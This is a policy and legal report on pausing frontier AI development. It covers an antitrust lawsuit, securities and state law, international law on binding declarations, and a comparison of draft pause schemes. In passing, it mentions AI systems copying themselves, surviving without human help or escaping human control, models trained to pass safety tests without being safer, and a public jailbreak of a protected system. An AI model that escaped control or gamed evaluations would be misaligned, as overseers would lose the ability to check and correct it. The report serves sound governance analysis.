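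On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. They claim that the companies largely made their deal on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions.

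The plaintiffs will have to show more than several executives praising the same idea. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and companies that behave alike have not necessarily agreed. None of the replies on 12 September set a date or a limit on training. SpaceXAI asked the judge to separate the claims against it from the rest and send them to arbitration. According to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), the judge refused to separate them. That November ruling kept SpaceXAI in the case but did not decide whether there was an agreement. The suit shows that a lab can face a nationwide claim within a week of endorsing a slower pace.

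*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Such an objection would have little chance of succeeding, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together even for a law that reduces competition. Labs therefore face much less legal risk if they jointly request a compulsory pause than if they agree to a voluntary one.

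### Guidance from the agencies

The quickest remedy would be for the antitrust agencies to explain what they will tolerate. The Justice Department and the FTC were already revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

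Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies assured companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the statement is a good template for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not necessarily for agreeing on the pace of development or on release dates. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue despite agency guidance, although a court may find the guidance persuasive.

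Existing statutes would give a pause agreement only partial protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a pause would. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protects companies that follow them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But Congress wrote that power mainly to increase the supply of things needed for defence, so it would be an awkward basis for an agreement to produce less.

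### The dispute over an exemption

In September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let labs negotiate a pause, but not necessarily carry it out. Senators had sought an AI antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

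Koenig's headline quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He fears that the leading companies would use both to keep challengers out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it once it is out of date, whereas Congress might write an exemption that changes in the technology soon make obsolete.

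Some critics think the companies don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. This is convincing for joint testing and threat reports, but much less convincing for a promise to stop training, which was the case that worried Felstead. Another obstacle, according to one of the Chamber's experts, is that guidance allowing safety to outweigh lost competition might contradict the *Professional Engineers* decision.

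Felstead also opposed a general exemption, because the AI industry is concentrated and labs could use a safety agreement as cover for ordinary collusion. He wanted a narrow mechanism with conditions. For a pause, these might include a capability trigger, an expiry date, public terms, a ban on discussing prices or customers, and an official who can end the arrangement. Several of these conditions would also help the pause work.

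### A pause that Congress orders

Felstead's cleanest solution was a statute that would require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring with their competitors. The statute would also bind US labs that refused to sign a pause pledge, so none of them could block the pause by staying out, but labs abroad could continue.

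Anthropic has been promoting a much narrower power. According to Tech Trenches, the company's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly favoured letting an agency block models that cross capability thresholds but lack matching safeguards.

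Several bipartisan bills include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump can still veto their bills. He has bristled at anything that could hold the AI industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

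In November, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. The groups want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order would halt five rivals at once without any agreement between them. But it is unlikely to be granted, because it would require a judge to supervise a whole industry under a general statute.

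### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more explicit, prohibiting agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

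But the EU has no equivalent of the per se rule. Even a serious restriction is lawful if the companies prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The carmakers had agreed to make their products less clean than they could have been, while labs would claim to be protecting the public. The Commission counts benefits to society only to the extent that the product's customers share them. A lower risk of a global disaster would benefit those customers along with everyone else, so labs would have a better argument under EU law than under US law. They would still have to prove that the pause reduces the risk and that no milder measure would be enough.

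### Punishing a false claim to have paused

Consumer and securities law apply to what a company says, whether or not it has a contract with anyone. The FTC can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. That could include a lab that advertised a pause while training in secret, but probably not one that honestly meant to pause, then changed its mind and announced it. Deception law therefore discourages secret cheating without penalizing open withdrawal, and the penalties in a pause agreement should do the same.

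The main difficulty is showing that the pledge mattered to customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to its maker's promise to stop training. California's courts have taken a fairly broad view of such claims. In 2002 the state's supreme court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Voters later narrowed the law, so a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property. The FTC does not have to show such a loss. It is already investigating several AI companies' disclosure and containment practices, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

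Investors have stronger rights. Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, on 26 October. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If an important statement in a prospectus is false, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For a later statement, such as Amodei's essay of 30 November, they would generally have to prove that it was knowingly or recklessly false.

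This gives outsiders some reason to believe the delay happened. Tech Trenches, which doubted almost everything else about the announcement, accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because a false prospectus carries legal risk. A lab that wanted its rivals to believe in a pause could likewise report it in its securities filings.

Securities law does not oblige a company to keep pausing, however. The company can resume development and disclose that it has done so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit evaluators even if no other company does, but considers the rest of its pacing plan useless unless the whole industry joins. So shareholders could hardly claim they were misled if Anthropic did not pause on its own.

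Shareholders might object to a pause that costs them money. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) state that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This duty helps directors defend a pause, but the public cannot use it to demand one, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue over how directors balance these interests.

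### State laws that hold labs to their own policies

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also prohibits them from making materially false statements about their compliance with the framework. If a lab writes a pause clause into its framework, the state can therefore enforce it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

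A developer can also revoke the promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. But the law does make it risky for a lab to quietly ignore a pause clause that is still on its website.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House in July, could have overridden rules like these because it would have barred new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a revised outline that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for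 One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The legal status of the White House Accord

The White House Accord is not a statute and is probably not a contract, so a court probably could not enforce it against the executives who signed it. Trump's description of it as "morally binding" has no legal effect. AI Central noted that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and sets no consequences for noncompliance. The dates that officials and companies added in December do not change its legal status. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could still face a deception case, because it would have misled the public about a fact.

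The Accord does not protect the labs from antitrust law either. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is usually lawful, but using those meetings to agree on a slowdown would be legally risky. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that such approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could authorise such a scheme. The signatories did leave room for a law by acknowledging that the Accord's measures may later "make sense to codify".

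### When a government is bound by its own statements

In principle, a government can bind itself more easily than a company can. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973 to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, did not appear, and kept testing despite an interim order to stop. In 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that the tests planned for that year would be the last in the atmosphere.

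In the *Nuclear Tests* judgment that December, the court held by nine votes to six that these statements had bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. A state that publicly declares what it will do, and intends to be bound, takes on a legal obligation even if no other state replies or promises anything in return. France had not reserved a right to change its mind, and the court refused to assume that France could do so arbitrarily. France kept its promise. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

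A conditional offer is less likely to bind a state. In 1975, Mali's president told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's findings on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this statement created no obligation, since the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. If the United States announced that it would pause AI development provided China did, judges could reason the same way, because the condition suggests that the United States is still negotiating.

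The UN's International Law Commission drew on these cases in its Guiding Principles of 2006, which are influential but not binding. To bind a state, a declaration must be public, clear and specific, and must come from someone with authority to commit the state, such as a head of government or foreign minister. If its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. Once bound, a state may not revoke its declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends particularly on any terms for withdrawal in the declaration, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

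These principles favour a state whose pledge sets out its terms for leaving. Eisenhower's pledge of August 1958 was for one year and lapsed if the Soviet Union tested, so the United States would have had a strong case for resuming tests when it did. The Soviet pledge of 1959 allowed the Soviet Union to resume only if Western powers tested. By 1961 the Soviet government was also citing Germany and Western military preparations, which its pledge did not mention. Under the later principles, it would have had to show that French tests counted as Western ones or that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

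The same doctrine exists for treaties, where courts apply it very narrowly. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw if an unforeseen change in circumstances that were an essential basis of its consent radically transforms what it still has to do. It may not rely on a change caused by its own breach. Hungary used this argument to justify abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed on with Czechoslovakia in 1977, citing the end of communism, poor economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and the treaty already allowed the parties to adjust their plans.

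A government probably could not legally justify leaving an AI pause by arguing that a rival had caught up or that someone had found a cheaper way to train models, because negotiators expect both developments and can write them into the exit clause. If the clause omits them, a government may have no lawful way to withdraw early, but the other parties may have no court that can enforce the pause. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only with the consent of the states involved, and the United States, China and Russia have given no general consent.

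## Draft schemes for an AI pause: what starts it, what ends it, who may leave

Courts can do little to hold a government to a pause and may refuse to enforce one between labs, so a pledge has to rely mostly on its own terms. People have published drafts of such terms since 2023, ranging from a clause in one company's safety policy to a proposed treaty between the United States and China. The drafts differ on whether to wait for evidence of danger before stopping, and on what a party may do if an outsider starts to catch up.

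### Waiting for a sign of danger

The simplest kind of scheme is an if-then commitment. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the ideas behind the labs' safety policies, described these commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic's first scaling policy was an if-then commitment.

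Karnofsky's main example is about weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is that a model could coach someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The coaching must give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting this help, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model, so it would probably have to stop development when warning signs appeared.

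Testing for such a capability is difficult. Ideally, researchers would compare how well novices could build a weapon with and without the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless substitutes or much easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails an easy task is probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't show that a model is. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a margin, so that the protections become compulsory before a model clearly has the capability. A wide margin will sometimes stop harmless models, and a narrow one may let a lab train the dangerous model before anyone notices.

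Supporters of pausing only once a danger condition is met argue that safety researchers learn more from powerful models, so a later pause makes better use of the time. It might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the political will to continue it. Labs can also agree to it more easily, since they don't have to give up anything they are already doing. But an immediate pause is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. Supporters of waiting reply that with a cautious trigger, the pause would be unlikely to start too late. For example, it could begin once a model passed ten tests of the skills it would need to copy itself and survive without human help.

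*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against waiting to start a pause, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive. AI chips also spread to more places during the wait and become harder to track. The disagreement is largely about whether tests can detect the danger before training creates it.

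An if-then commitment can leave one lab pausing alone, so Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that lets a lab stop complying if someone else who is not complying is close to building more capable models. The lab itself would judge what counts as close. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and hoped that regulators could begin to take over within about two years. California has since partly done so through SB 53.

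### One failed test stops every lab

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), applied the danger condition to a group of labs. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers are told, and they stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
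5. The developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

The pause also covers new releases, access to similar models already on sale, and publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett suggested making the safety threshold stricter than the danger threshold, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. They left open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. The second question could cause as much trouble as the first, because a lab whose model had failed would want a broad definition that also stopped its rivals, while the rivals would want a narrow one.

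They described four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who checks that labs have paused | Who decides when they may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each lab for itself |
| Contract between labs | The labs | The labs together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett considered the voluntary version the easiest to start and the least reliable. A contract would add penalties, but a lab could pay them and carry on. They thought the shared auditor offered the best balance of usefulness and feasibility for now, and that governments should eventually make pausing a legal requirement.

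In the auditor version, each lab signs a separate agreement with the same auditor. The lab agrees to let the auditor test its models and tell the other labs about any failure, to stop when the auditor reports a failure at any lab, and to resume only with the auditor's permission. The labs don't have to negotiate with one another, which Alaga and Schuett hoped would reduce the antitrust risk. In 2023 they thought only one organisation, now called METR, could do the job. METR staff now assess risks inside Anthropic, but they would need much wider powers to start or end a pause at several labs.

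A scheme in which one failure stops everyone is open to abuse. A leading lab could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a lab that had fallen behind could trigger one to gain time. Labs might also train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett proposed secret test questions to counter this. Ending a pause could also cause a sudden jump in capability if a lab limited to small models had used the time to develop better training methods and then applied them all at once to a large model.

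### A treaty that begins with a halt

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Its limits would apply from the start, without a danger condition to trigger them. They would cover a coalition led by the United States and China first, and then as many other countries as would join.

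The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the rule on approval quickly, but would find it hard to break the outright ban.

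A limit on computing power isn't enough on its own, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a lab could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or AI chips more efficient. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

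An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would settle disputes. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But inspections would require consensus, so either founding member could block one on its own territory. Both countries would also gather their own intelligence and receive all the data the agreement's technical staff collected, so they would not depend entirely on inspections.

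A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only members may own or run chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. The draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres.

Harsh penalties for leaving can deter countries from signing, but that effect is weaker here because a country that never joined would face the same treatment. The threat is weakest against the United States and China, because enforcement against either would depend mainly on the other.

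Scher and colleagues did not specify the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. They suggested several years of success in solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under international monitoring. They acknowledged that no government yet had the political will for such an agreement, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency.

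### How a limit could end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier weapons and environmental treaties were meant to end. None named an achievement, such as removing the danger, that would end the treaty. They mainly covered members who wanted to leave early. Finke therefore compared several conditions for ending a limit on AI training, rating each on whether it would reflect the real level of risk and whether governments could easily tell that it had been met.

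| What ends or loosens the limit | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members all agree, with no condition set in advance | Medium | High | The limit outlasts the risk |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Labs spend the last months preparing to race |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | Others dispute its reasons |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone causes incidents to keep the limit in place |
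| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | A country whose participation is required holds out |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments and experts disagree about what is enough |
| A new body sets the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | Members cannot agree on what it proposes |

The "medium" rating for a lack of incidents seems too high. Finke warned that a good safety record under the limit would be weak evidence about what would happen without it, because the models in use would be less capable than the ones labs would build next.

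Progress on safety is the most relevant condition for lifting a pause, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke described an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful material. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had used the first test as their condition, they would have lifted the pause too early.

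Finke's recommendation combines several of these options. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

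This gives considerable power to a member that wants the limit to end, because it can reject the proposed conditions and then refuse the extension. The draft by Scher and colleagues favours the more cautious members, because its restrictions are meant to continue until the danger has passed. A government afraid of being trapped in an agreement would find Finke's version easier to sign.

Five years is also a long time to rely only on a limit on computing power, because AI would keep improving under it, as Finke acknowledged. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run at the limit after five years would match one using about 240 times as much computing today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research. In Gan's main example, where countries keep adding chips, a pause can hold for less than two years.

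### Stopping before the other side agrees

Both international drafts require the United States and China to reach an agreement before a pause begins. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead recommended pausing AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer was serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal, possibly one like the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

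If China did not respond, the pause would use up the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months, while in Gan's model it would take about 12. Either period is short for negotiating a treaty. The nuclear test ban talks that opened in 1958 took almost five years to produce one.

China could also keep talking without agreeing while its labs caught up. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and wants to keep at least two months of it. If Chinese labs close the gap by one month for each month of the pause, the talks have four months to succeed. The United States could announce that deadline in advance and offer to continue past it only if China took a specific step, such as opening a large data centre to inspectors. That would make it harder for China to benefit from delay, but would risk ending the talks when they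 were close to success.

A proposal posted on an internet forum in June 2026 would risk much less at the start. Each lab would delay its next major release by two weeks if the others did the same. After each release, the minimum gap before that lab's next one would grow by about two weeks, up to an agreed ceiling, and labs would use the extra time for safety tests. If a lab broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again.

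Suppose labs that normally release a model every six weeks agree to lengthen the gaps to 8, 10, 12 weeks and so on. Six releases would take 78 weeks instead of 36. If lab B broke the agreement and released early, everyone would see it that day. If lab A had already finished its own model, it could then release it at once and would lose only a few weeks of sales.

These delays are easy to reverse, which also limits what they achieve. A lab that has postponed a release still has the finished model and can use it to develop the next one. The delays would give outsiders more time to test and prepare for each model, but might hardly slow the underlying research.

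Lifland's estimates suggest that the effect of a delay depends heavily on which activity labs delay. If every lab waited 60 to 90 days before using each improved model in its own research, as Amodei recommended, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in force as progress accelerated. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. All these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They suggest that the staged delays would slow AI development more if they applied to labs' internal use of new models, but rivals cannot see that use from outside, so verifying compliance would require inspectors.

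### The schemes compared

The table uses the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing. None of the schemes sets an activation threshold as exact as the sample pledge's three signatures, so the third column lists who would have to take part.

| Scheme | What starts it | Who must take part | How others check | What lifts it | How a party leaves early | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
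| If-then commitment (Carnegie Endowment) | A dangerous capability | One lab | Outside audits, if the lab allows them | Protections are ready | Escape clause if a rival that does not comply is about to overtake | The lab, and later a regulator |
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) | Any member's model fails a test | Labs that hire the auditor | The auditor's access to models | A safety threshold | No separate exit clause | The auditor |
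| Treaty to halt progress (Scher and colleagues) | The agreement itself | The US and China, then others | Chip tracking, inspections and spying | Proof that AI can advance safely | 12 months' notice | The Executive Council |
| Five-year limit (Finke) | The agreement itself | NATO members and China, in the case Finke considers | Monitoring of computing power | Agreed conditions, or expiry | 4 months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The members, advised by a new body |
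| Pause first (Lifland) | The decision to pause | The US alone at first | Up to the later deal | A deal replaces it, or talks fail | Free to resume | The US |
| Staged delays | An agreed first delay | Labs willing to match one another | Public release dates | Labs agree to shorten the gaps | Shorten the gaps if another lab defects | Outside scorekeepers |

Outsiders can easily check release dates, but delaying a release slows research very little. A research ban would slow AI development more but be the hardest to verify. The schemes that start without waiting for an agreement let the pausing party leave freely, while the international drafts require parties to give notice of withdrawal.

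### When an outsider is six months from catching up

Suppose the United States and China have signed the agreement, and American intelligence suspects that a third country that hasn't signed will match their best models in six months. The United States immediately gives notice that it will withdraw. Its next training run will take three months once it is free to start.

| Months from now | With Finke's 4-month notice | With the 12-month notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
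|---|---|---|
| 4 | The US starts training | The US is still bound |
| 6 | The outsider catches up | The outsider catches up, unless someone stops it |
| 7 | The US finishes its new model | The US is still bound |
| 12 | – | The US may leave, but loses its right to run large numbers of AI chips |

Finke chose a four-month notice period with a similar case in mind, in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Construction has taken at least four months even in the fastest case so far, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the data centre opened. But if the United States first spent two months checking its intelligence, it would still be bound until the day the outsider caught up. The clause therefore gives governments a reason to leave on weak evidence.

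China would have a reason to give notice on the same day, because if it waited a month, the United States could start training a month earlier. One government's suspicion, even if mistaken, could thus end the whole agreement in four months. China could instead use the notice period to persuade the United States to stay, for example by helping to pressure the outsider or agreeing to raise the limit for both countries. It could also argue that the events were not extraordinary, but Finke does not say how members should treat a withdrawal they consider unjustified. In Finke's scenario, no member can shut down another's data centres, so China could do little beyond damaging America's reputation.

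Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States would try to stop the outsider, because leaving the agreement would not help in time. It would share its evidence with the Council and ask other members to restrict chip exports, impose sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these steps failed or there was no time for them, it could sabotage or attack the outsider's data centres. It would need "credible evidence", not just suspicion, and the attack would have to be proportionate. The draft does not require the Council's permission beforehand, but the Council, on which the United States would have a seat, would review the attack and could recommend sanctions if it found the attack unjustified.

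The other members would have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack, but the outsider would have made no such promise and might strike back. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons could also start a nuclear war.

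Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The choice between 4 and 12 months' notice therefore depends mainly on whether the members can find and stop a rival outside the agreement. If they can, they have less need of a quick exit; otherwise, a long notice period leaves them bound while a less cautious country overtakes them.
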